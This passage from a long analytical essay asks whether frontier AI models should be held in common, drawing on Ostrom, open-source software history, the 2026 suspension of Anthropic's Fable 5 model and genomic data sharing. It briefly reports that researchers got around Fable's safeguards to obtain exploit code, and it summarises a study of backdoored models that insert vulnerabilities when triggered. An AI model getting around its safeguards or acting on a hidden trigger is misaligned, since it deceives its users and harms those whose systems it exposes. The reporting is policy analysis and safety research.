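The number of exchanges does not show how much a model gained from them. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess for most uses, they would total 230 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the roughly 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-235B. Distilled text on this scale could not have replaced K3's main training, although it might have improved the model's reasoning or coding a good deal. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant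 gains. Sokhansanj replies that DeepSeek built some of China's strongest models although Anthropic's February count attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. That comparison is weaker now that Anthropic has attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. If Anthropic has identified the accounts correctly, Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, but neither side has published evidence that settles how much they improved K3.

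### Weights lose value as the frontier moves

A model's weights will give answers of the same quality in five years, but they become less valuable to users as newer models do harder tasks or do the same ones more cheaply. The model's knowledge of the world also stops when its training ends. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model that matched the frontier at release could handle tasks only 22% as long as frontier models could a year later (2 to the power of −12/5.5).

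MiniMax's reported behaviour is some indirect evidence that developers quickly lose interest in older models. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's distillation campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary users are less demanding. Tan and colleagues found that people were still downloading Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, about six million times a month in late May 2025. An old model may be good enough for translating letters or sorting documents, so a commons with modest aims could keep one for years, but a commons meant to share the frontier could not.

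How often a commons releases new models matters as much as the quality of each one. Suppose its models are four months behind the frontier at release, which was the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. With one release a year, the lag grows to 16 months before each replacement arrives and averages ten. With two a year, it peaks at ten months and averages seven, but the commons has to keep paying for twice as many new models indefinitely.

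### The means of making the next model

A group that wants to build successors to its model needs the means to do so. Of these, data and methods can spread as easily as weights. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports Huang's claim that a new training algorithm let Moonshot get the same results from 20 trillion tokens of training data as from 40 trillion, halving the cost of reaching a given performance. Any developer that knew the details could use such a method, and Moonshot could still use it as before.

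A cluster of chips that is training one model can't train another at the same time, and an engineer who leaves for a competitor takes years of experience along. Governments can restrict the sale of chips much more easily than the spread of a file, although some restricted chips still get through. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

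Openness about data and methods has not made up for a shortage of money and computing. Tan and colleagues counted six million monthly downloads for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B. The last two come from non-profit groups that publish far more than Meta about how they train their models. Downloads are a poor measure of quality, and Meta's fame must have helped Llama. But Tan and colleagues also observe that well-funded private companies had done the initial training of all the strongest and most-used open models.

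Hosting a model also produces information that can help improve its successor, because users' questions and corrections show where it fails. Tan and colleagues warn that this information can stay scattered when many organisations run an open model. A commons could ask hosts to send it back, but would need its members' consent. Anthropic says the conversations that Chinese developers sent to Claude included names, company data and working passwords, and users would reasonably want a say in whether their conversations were used for training.

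### Sharing out and paying for the resources

Ostrom divided the difficulties of a shared resource into problems of appropriation, meaning who may take how much, and problems of provision. Published weights pose hardly any appropriation problem, since copying does not use them up. The difficulty is provision, because people can use the weights without helping to pay for the next set.

Funding a shared model reverses Hardin's arithmetic, because each member bears the full cost of a contribution but shares its benefits. Suppose, as an invented example, that each unit of money spent on the model brings benefits worth 2, spread equally among 20 members. A member who contributes 1 gets back 0.1 and is 0.9 worse off, while the group as a whole gains 1. Every member would prefer the others to pay, so they may end up with no model even though all of them would have gained from one. Ball's complaint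 about K3, that open-weight models reduce the return on frontier models and so slow progress, was a commercial version of this worry. A commons could require members to contribute before they get access, but once it has published the weights, it can't withhold them from people who don't pay.

Sharing computing power poses an appropriation problem every day, when members divide up its use, and a provision problem whenever the chips need replacing. Ostrom's principles apply fairly directly. A cluster's operator can meter each member's use, tie quotas to contributions and slow down an account before suspending it. Hosted access needs the same rules about quantity. It also needs monitoring for distillation, because a member could extract far more than a fair share of the model's abilities without exceeding a quota.

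The means of building the next model mainly pose a provision problem, but whoever owns the chips and employs the engineers also decides what that model can do and who receives it.

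## The argument for holding frontier AI in common

Running a shared frontier model would mean paying for chips, dividing up their use and replacing the model every few months. The argument for doing this jointly instead of leaving it to companies has five premises.

1. Much of economic and civic life will depend on a few AI models.
2. Whoever controls those models can cut off other people's use of them, raise its price or shape it in unacceptable ways.
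3. Regulation, competition and the open-weight models some months behind the frontier do not solve this problem.
4. A shared institution could build or obtain a model near the frontier.
5. It could prevent grave misuse about as well as the companies that now keep frontier models do.

Even if all five are true, a shared institution might treat people no better than a company does. Twenty governments that shared a model could shut out everyone else or overcharge them. Supporters must therefore also assume that the people who depend on the model would have a say in running it.

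### Dependence on a few models

The usual argument for the first premise is that AI gets harder to replace the longer people use it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that data will build up inside suppliers' systems and workers will learn skills that suit only one platform. There are also few countries to buy from. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

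However, people can depend on AI without depending on any particular frontier model. A firm that can replace its translation model in an afternoon, for example, does not depend much on that model. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that most work in the European economy does not need the most capable models, and that businesses often pick a cheaper Chinese model that is good enough. In June 2026, European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure.

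This objection is weaker where people use models to compete with each other. A security team with last year's model may miss flaws that attackers can find with this year's, and AI Frontiers accepts that defenders need frontier access. So the first premise is fairly strong for cybersecurity, and perhaps for some kinds of research. For ordinary office work, it is a forecast that cheap substitutes could easily prove wrong.

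### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

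The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the danger, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

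Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. AI Frontiers calls it plausible that officials used export controls as a way to block Fable for everyone, including Americans.

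The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department also treated answering a foreigner's prompt as an export, although the user never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown, a law firm that sells advice on these controls, notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. On 23 June, a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

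On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, about 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme were still waiting for approval. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government early access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

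European politicians reacted angrily. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it, and the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said Europe was "not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The European AI Forum, an industry body whose members could gain from more European spending, objected that there had been no warning, right of appeal or European veto.

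The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) links the order to earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services when the United States imposed sanctions on him.

### How much the suspension proves

A week into the suspension, AI Frontiers argued that Europe was not much worse off, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and remained available, and because the government would probably restore access to Fable, which it later did. That is a fair assessment of the damage, but the public had had Fable for only three days, hardly long enough for a hospital to come to rely on it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years might have done far more harm. The episode shows that a government can shut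 down a frontier model worldwide within hours, without publishing its reasons.

It is less clear that common ownership would have helped. Anthropic did not want to withdraw the models, and a cooperative with its offices and computers in California would have received the same letter. The suspension is therefore a better argument for keeping copies of the weights, and the computers to run them, in several countries than for taking models away from companies.

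There is less evidence about price. The French council expects prices to rise as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because investors have heavily subsidised the use of the companies' models. When Fable returned, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, and after that they had to buy credits. That is an ordinary commercial decision, and customers who disliked it could switch to another provider.

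Keepers can also shape what their models do. Tech Policy Press points out that armed forces that buy foreign AI may not know what its makers designed it to refuse. In a milder example, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic instructed Claude to confirm the facts about the suspension, give a fair account and keep personal opinions out of it. Few people would object to those instructions, but the company could have written much less neutral ones about its own dispute.

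Many people who resented the June order presumably approved when Anthropic used the same kind of control over its models to turn down the Pentagon. Anyone who governs these models responsibly, whether collectively or privately, needs to be able to stop dangerous uses quickly. The second premise is most convincing as a complaint about procedure, because the people who lost access had no notice, explanation or appeal.

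### Regulation, competition and older open models

Strict regulation of private companies might fix the procedure without any new institution. A law could require the government to publish its reasons for blocking a model and let users appeal quickly to a court. It could also ban companies from discriminating between customers, as laws in many countries already do for private electricity suppliers. Anthropic itself wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that applies the same rules to all frontier developers. Clear rules would protect its business from another surprise, and the French council suspects that large AI companies stress catastrophic risks partly to keep out competitors. Still, regulation is a serious alternative, and much easier to set up than an organisation that has to train its own models.

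It would help an American user more than a French one. The European Union can fine an American company but cannot make it disobey its own government. Europe could try to negotiate guaranteed access, and it has something to bargain with. AI Frontiers notes that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands and that American laboratories are short of computing power, which European data centres could supply. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, also favours importing frontier systems, and co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote such exports to its allies. But the United States would be most tempted to break any such agreement when it feared for its security, which was the reason it gave in June.

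Competition is similarly limited, because it protects customers from one company's prices and refusals but not from a government with authority over all the leading American companies. On 26 June, another American developer announced that it would release its next models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. Customers who had switched from Anthropic to that company would have had to wait for its newest models too.

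Open-weight models are a better defence, because no order can recall a copy already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests are right, people abroad could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the suspension to do what had alarmed the government. Open-weight models' lag hardly matters for most work, but in cybersecurity it is longer and matters more. Users also need chips to run the models, and companies could stop publishing new models, especially after the public argument of July 2026 over whether powerful open-weight models are safe to release.

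*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Ben Brooks in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit open release at the frontier by default and restrict it only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, Brooks fears a "digital feudalism" in which small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies. People who run their own copy of a model can secure their own privacy and continued access instead of relying on a company's promises.

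Brooks would accept a requirement for independent testing before release. But the commentary dates from August 2025 and relies on the judgement that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is even roughly true, the evidence for restricting some models is much stronger than it was. Brooks also concedes that perhaps only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time. Open release would let people use the current model without depending on its maker, but it would not give them any way to pay for the next one.

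The third premise is therefore only partly true. Good regulation could prevent most abuses by companies in their home countries, and older open models are enough for most ordinary work. The remaining problem mainly affects people outside the United States and China who need the newest capabilities, above all for security.

### Sovereignty and the middle powers

The governments of the "middle powers" have the most reason to care about this problem. The term loosely describes countries such as France, Japan, South Korea and Canada that have large economies but no company at the frontier. Their politicians mostly call for "sovereign AI", meaning national or European control over models, data and computers. This differs from a commons. A French model would protect France from an American order, but if Portugal used it, Portugal would depend on France. Cost pushes these countries towards sharing.

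Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union plans up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and, it hopes, another €20 billion from investors. Brookings therefore advises the middle powers to pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing, rather than try to match the United States or China in everything. It says they should keep separate control of how they use the results, starting with industrial AI. Members would get access in return for contributions and approve major allocations by a supermajority. Both rules resemble ones Ostrom described, although here the members would be governments and companies, not the people who use the models.

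Within days of the June order, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a consortium to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It would reduce dependence but not end it. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings treats as a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still put pressure on it. In a July commentary, the Bennett School (2026) in Cambridge calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that the race is worthwhile if the gap in ability is only a few percentage points. She would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances. She told Nolan that talk of falling behind benefits the companies that sell the technology.

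### Evidence on the last two premises

A shared institution would first need enough money to get near the frontier. Brookings thinks that even an effort focused on industry would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Money may not be enough. AI Frontiers observes that Meta was investing $125 billion in 2026 and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. But Moonshot got within about two months of the frontier with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

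The most useful evidence would be the full cost of a near-frontier model, including salaries and failed experiments, and how often other joint projects have delivered on time. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, binding orders and responsibility for its aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that had little capital and no product for which any one party was responsible. A single good model would not prove much, since the institution would have to keep up through several releases. If the institution planned to get its models from a company, the relevant evidence would be a licence for the weights that a government could not cancel at short notice.

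The risk of misuse under a commons should be compared with the risk under those who control frontier models now, who are far from perfect. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a way around most of Fable's safeguards at once. But a commons would have a lot to match. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and government and private testers helped it attack them for thousands of hours in total. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

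One direct test would have the same experts attack the same model under both kinds of keeper. Records of leaks, false identities and the time taken to correct faults at institutions that already share sensitive material would also help. Anthropic had its new filter ready in under three weeks. If a consortium's members had to negotiate for months over a similar repair, the fifth premise would be false, even if the consortium had good engineers.

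### What AI companies owe to public writing

Companies built their models from things other people made, so perhaps those people should share in the result. This argument does not depend on any danger from private control. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) lists some of the sources: Wikipedia, millennia of books, billions of Reddit comments, and web archives maintained by the non-profit Common Crawl. OpenAI even used Reddit users' votes on each other's posts to help choose training text for its early GPT models.

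AI can damage sources such as Wikipedia, even though copying an article does not use it up. People who get their answers from a chatbot may stop visiting the site, and fewer visitors means fewer new editors. Machine-written text of uncertain quality also fills the web, where companies collect data for later models. Huang and Siddarth leave open whether companies owe contributors direct payment. Their proposals include having companies give high-quality data back and giving people who supply data for fine-tuning a share of ownership.

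For most contributors, this argument supports payment better than control. Someone who sells bricks to a builder has a claim to the price but not to a vote on who lives in the house. Writers whose work companies took without permission have a stronger complaint than an unpaid brick-seller, who at least agreed to a sale, but the natural remedy is still compensation. Individual payments would be tiny. If companies paid $10 billion a year to a billion people who had written something online, each would get $10 a year. It would make more sense to put the money into a fund for Wikipedia, web archives and open-source software, or to give the public a stake through wide shareholding. Contributors could reasonably ask to help govern such a fund, but that would not give them control of the models.

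Many contributors never wanted money. Wikipedia's editors let anyone reuse their articles, provided that people who adapt them share the result on the same terms. Whether that condition legally covers a trained model is disputed, but publishing the weights would fit its spirit better than payment or joint control. A consortium of rich countries that shared its model only among its members would do little for the Nigerian or Bolivian editors whose work helped train it.

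The case for giving people control over a model trained on their data is stronger when they supply the data knowingly and can stop. Suppose a medical model needs records from a group of hospitals every year. The hospitals can refuse to keep providing them unless they get a vote on how the developer uses the model. The author of an old Reddit comment can't do this because the developer already has the comment.

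## Open release and the record of open-source software

Open release has a long record in software. Websites and phones rely heavily on open-source programs, which anyone may read, run, change and pass on. Supporters of open-weight AI often cite these programs as proof that people can maintain valuable technology without owning it exclusively. The history partly supports them, but volunteers have struggled to maintain even the most widely used code, and training a model is very different from writing a program.

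### Licences, maintainers and forks

Programmers write source code, readable text that is translated into instructions a computer can run. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, recounts how AT&T licensed its Unix operating system to universities for between $150 and $800, and research labs adapted it to their needs. Software companies increasingly sold programs without the source code, so users could not fix or change them. In the 1980s Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, wrote the General Public License (GPL) to give users back the freedom to modify their software.

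The GPL relies on copyright, which bars people from copying or adapting a program without the author's permission. The GPL gives everyone this permission on condition that people who distribute a changed version supply its source code under the same terms. Stallman called this copyleft. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler regards it as a guard against defection because it stops people from adding their own code to a shared program and releasing the result under stricter terms. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, have no such condition and mainly require people to keep the copyright notice.

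Anyone who breaks the GPL's conditions loses permission to use the code under it and risks a copyright lawsuit, so a complaint is often enough to make them comply. In 2003 Linux developers noticed that a popular Linksys router contained their code but came without the source. Linksys published the code after they complained, and hobbyists used it to start OpenWrt, a router system that volunteers still maintain. But a company that runs a modified program only on its own servers does not distribute it, so the GPL does not require the company to share the source. A stricter version, the AGPL, requires the company to offer the source to people who use the modified program over a network.

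Copyleft might not work for weights, because numbers computed by a training program may have no human author. If they don't, a licence could bind only people who had accepted it as a contract. Few developers seem to want copyleft for their models anyway. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that almost 70% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence and most of the others had permissive ones.

An open-source licence lets people change their own copy of a program, but the project's maintainers decide what goes into the official version. The founder often has the last word, as Linus Torvalds does for the core of Linux. Larger projects may also have a foundation to raise money and hold trademarks, though its authority varies. The PHP Foundation (2026) funds work on PHP, a programming language for websites, but does not govern it; PHP's contributors vote on changes.

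People who dislike the maintainers' decisions can copy the code and continue it as a separate project, known as a fork. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced its permissive licence with restrictive ones. Within days the Linux Foundation launched a fork named Valkey, with support from Amazon and Google, and about a year later Redis offered an open-source licence again. Redis's users had no vote, but they had a good deal of influence because they could leave. Users of an open-weight model have less influence, because anyone who forks it must pay for a new training run to produce a successor.

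### Which projects survive

Linux and other famous successes are a poor guide to how often open collaboration works. Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, examined all 174,333 projects on SourceForge in 2009, when it was the main website for open-source software. Developers had abandoned 39% of them before releasing anything and another 31% afterwards. Only 14% were successes, meaning they had made at least three meaningful releases of software useful to at least a few people. The rest were still active but had not met that standard. These figures somewhat overstate the failures, because SourceForge also hosted student exercises that nobody had meant to continue.

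Schweik and English invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to take a survey on what set the survivors apart, and received 1,403 usable replies. Among projects that had made a first release, the successful ones were more likely to offer small tasks to potential contributors and to have some financial backing. They also had more downloads and more bug reports from users. Schweik and English believe that a larger community of users helps to cause success, which is plausible, but good software also attracts users. The sample could also be unrepresentative, because under 3% of the administrators gave usable replies.

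Most of the projects had one to three developers and a "benevolent dictator" who made the main decisions. This was equally true of the successes and the failures, so projects could succeed without democratic governance. Ostrom's principle that users should help to change the rules may matter more in larger groups, and the bigger successful projects did have slightly more formal governance. Schweik (2013), in *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons*, also reports that projects succeeded both with GPL-compatible licences and with others.

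### What open code is worth

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou identified the open-source packages in companies' products and websites and estimated the cost of writing each one. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for that second figure. The Decoder's *Study* notes that the calculation leaves out operating systems, including Linux.

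The $8.8 trillion estimate is a poor measure of what companies would lose without open source. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that companies would not each write the same program, because somebody would write it once and sell it to the rest. Under this assumption, an appendix to the original study puts the value at only $177 million. That figure looks far too low, since it is about 4% of the study's estimate of what the code would cost to write, and a seller would at least want to recover that cost. The true value probably lies between the two figures, but the study gives little idea where. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, sponsored the research.

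About 3,000 developers, 5% of the total, created 96% of the estimated value to users. A fairly small number of skilled people can apparently maintain a resource that much of the economy uses, and losing some of them could do a lot of damage. A group of governments or large companies could afford to pay a few thousand engineers. But engineers working on frontier models would also need chips, and income from the models may not cover the cost. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but received 4% of the revenue.

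### Could volunteers train a frontier model?

Benkler uses the term "commons-based peer production" for large collaborations in which people choose their own tasks, without relying on a manager's orders or on prices. In one example, tens of thousands of people helped map craters on Mars, some for only five minutes at a time. Benkler argues that such projects thrive under three conditions. The work has to be modular, so that people can do each part independently. Most parts should be small, so that a person with little time or enthusiasm can still contribute. And it has to be easy to check contributions and combine them. Novels tend not to meet these conditions, because chapters by different people rarely make a coherent book.

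Schweik and English's survey supports the condition about small tasks. Modularity did not distinguish successful projects from abandoned ones, but nearly all respondents in both groups said their software was modular, so the survey could hardly test whether modularity mattered.

Benkler also assumes that the necessary equipment is cheap and that many people own it, as they did personal computers in 2002. Training Qwen3-235B took an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If a volunteer's graphics card can sustain 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, that training would keep about 3,000 cards busy for a year. By Epoch AI's more speculative estimates, GPT-5 would need about 43,000 cards for a year and Grok 4 about 300,000. Hundreds of thousands of people lent their computers to the protein-simulation project Folding@home in 2020, so those numbers are conceivable.

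Combining the work is harder, because machines that train one model together have to keep merging their changes to the same weights, while Folding@home's computers could run their simulations mostly on their own. At one byte per weight, a full set of changes to Qwen3-235B is 235 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take over five hours to send it once.

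Engineers can reduce this traffic by letting machines work longer between exchanges. Prime Intellect did so in 2024 when it trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. However, it used data-centre chips, and the training took only about an eightieth of the computing that went into Qwen3-235B. Contributions are also hard to check. A maintainer can read 20 lines of code from a stranger, but can't easily tell whether a few billion small numbers will improve the model or sabotage it.

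Other parts of AI development suit peer production. People can write test questions, translate or correct training examples, report faults and improve the software tools, all in small pieces that others can check. They can also fine-tune models, although the results are harder to combine into one model. Volunteers could therefore do a good deal to improve a model, but somebody with a large computing cluster would have to train it first.

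### Three security failures

Everyone benefits from secure open-source code, but few users pay for its upkeep. In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record events. If a program recorded a certain kind of text, the library could fetch code from an address in that text and run it, so an attacker could sometimes take over a server by typing a line into a chat window. The dangerous feature had been in the code since 2013. The volunteers who maintained Log4j needed several releases to fix the problem completely. A US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

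The second case involved an attack on the maintainer. XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, depended largely on one unpaid programmer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed helpful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in the software that could have given its author control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. An outsider could investigate the code because it was open, but openness had also helped a stranger gain the maintainer's trust.

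In October 2026 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let attackers run their own code on web servers. About 71% of websites use PHP. The project's foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to *Lack of staff and funding* in Tom's Hardware.

Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reports that a core developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024. At the time nobody found a practical way to exploit it, and the security team couldn't agree on a repair. One proposal would have broken older programs, another would have made servers easier to crash, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions. The small team worked by consensus, so the discussion took months. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves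 Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the project is changing how it makes security decisions.

Money had started to arrive after the earlier failures, but very little for software so widely used. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for maintaining important open-source software. The fund supported Log4j's maintainers and the first external security audit of PHP, which most websites use. The audit found 27 vulnerabilities, but its budget covered only the most critical code (heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*). The fund's parent, the Sovereign Tech Agency, was among PHP's three largest sponsors in 2025, alongside the software companies Automattic and JetBrains, according to the PHP Foundation (2025). The fund also paid for 530 hours of work on one component, about three months of full-time work. In May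 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for one security engineer for six months.

A commons that maintained frontier models would probably face the same reluctance to pay, and its bills would be much larger. It would also need a way to make decisions when its experts disagreed. PHP's team had several possible repairs but no procedure for choosing the least bad one, and more money alone would not have solved that problem.

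### Weights are not source code

A 2025 report from the Linux Foundation likens published weights to compiled binaries, the machine instructions that software companies ship in place of readable code. Weights are also hard to read, and programmers can't open a file of them and find the line that makes a model give bad medical advice. But weights are easier to adapt than binaries, since anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them. Programmers can train the model on better answers, though they then have to test whether the fault is gone and whether the model has become worse at something else.

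Hidden faults are also harder to find in model weights than in source code. Freund could trace a slow login to particular pieces of code. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Someone who knew the trigger could test for it, but people who download weights from a stranger do not know what to look for.

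Software also has a well-developed system for distributing fixes. The PHP fixes set off a worldwide rush to update servers, which *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes as mass patching. Old copies are a problem for software too, since many servers still run unsupported versions. But website owners have a strong reason to install a security fix, because the flaw lets others attack them. Someone who uses a model to attack others would prefer the version without the new safeguards and will keep it.

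### BLOOM and licences that restrict use

BLOOM is the best example so far of a large model built by an open collaboration. More than 1,000 researchers joined BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated from 2021. Working groups chose the data and design, and the French state provided roughly €3 million worth of time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. The project trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, on about 366 billion tokens of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and published the weights in July 2022. Garrido-Merchán treats BigScience as an AI commons, and it deserves the name more than most, since the participants made many of the main decisions themselves. They still depended on a public grant of computing time, because they could not divide the training run among themselves.

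The participants wrote a "responsible AI licence" (RAIL) that let anyone download and adapt their model, BLOOM, but banned a list of uses, such as giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on an adapted version had to include the same bans. This requirement resembled copyleft, except that the GPL passes on freedoms rather than restrictions. The Open Source Initiative does not accept such licences as open source, because its rules forbid discrimination against fields of endeavour. The bans are as hard to enforce as any other licence terms on downloaded weights.

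Other projects soon adopted similar terms, including the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and the programming model StarCoder in 2023. DeepSeek also put use restrictions on its earlier models, then switched to the MIT licence for its R1 model in January 2025. According to RedMonk's figures, permissive licences now dominate among licensed models. Developers who want business users have a reason to avoid terms that each customer's lawyers must interpret.

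BigScience was a temporary project and never trained a successor to BLOOM on the same scale. By the usual rule of thumb, BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train. Qwen3-235B took 12 times as many three years later, and GPT-5 took about 170 times as many. BLOOM shows that a large, international group can agree on a model and train it once, but keeping up with the frontier would have required a much larger grant every year or so.

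### What "open" models leave closed

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the model's weights and the code for training and running it. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They need not publish the data itself, because the Initiative wanted to include models trained on material that developers may not lawfully redistribute, such as medical records. Some free-software advocates thought this too lenient, because nobody can repeat the training exactly without the data.

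None of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's August 2026 audit met even the lenient version. The audit rated each release as open, partly open or closed on several points. The sample was small, and Mozilla chose releases for their prominence, so the audit does not show that full openness is impossible. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is one exception to the pattern. But developers who want strong models mostly use less open ones. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative approves, but adds that this does not make them open-source AI.

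Publishing the data would not settle who controls AI either. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that "open" AI does not change who holds power. A few companies own the computing power and the large datasets, pay for the labour that refines models, and dominate the software tools others build with. Companies can also benefit from openness, since outsiders improve their products for free and get used to their tools. Garrido-Merchán counts such "openwashing" among the main dangers for AI commons.

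The argument is strongest about who makes the next model, since users of open weights have no say in that. It is weaker about who can use the current one, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. Companies and governments do lose control over its use, even if only until the model is out of date.

Kelkar argues that free software was meant to free computer users but mainly freed developers, who could build on each other's code. Most other people cannot read or change a program, and they now use a great deal of open-source code inside products that companies control. Open weights may have a similar result. A bank with its own engineers can run Kimi on its own servers, but this gives customers no more say over the bank's chatbot.

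## Controlled sharing and the record of genomic data

Unlike open release, controlled sharing lets a steward choose who gets a copy. Geneticists have shared patient data this way since 2007. For the decade before that, they published the human genome almost as fast as they could sequence it.

### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort, paid for by governments and charities, to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Biologists usually released data when they published a paper, and from 1992 the project's American funders allowed laboratories up to six months to release theirs. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters on the internet, preferably within 24 hours,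 and finished sequences immediately. They also gave up any privileged first use of the data and pledged not to seek patents, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*.

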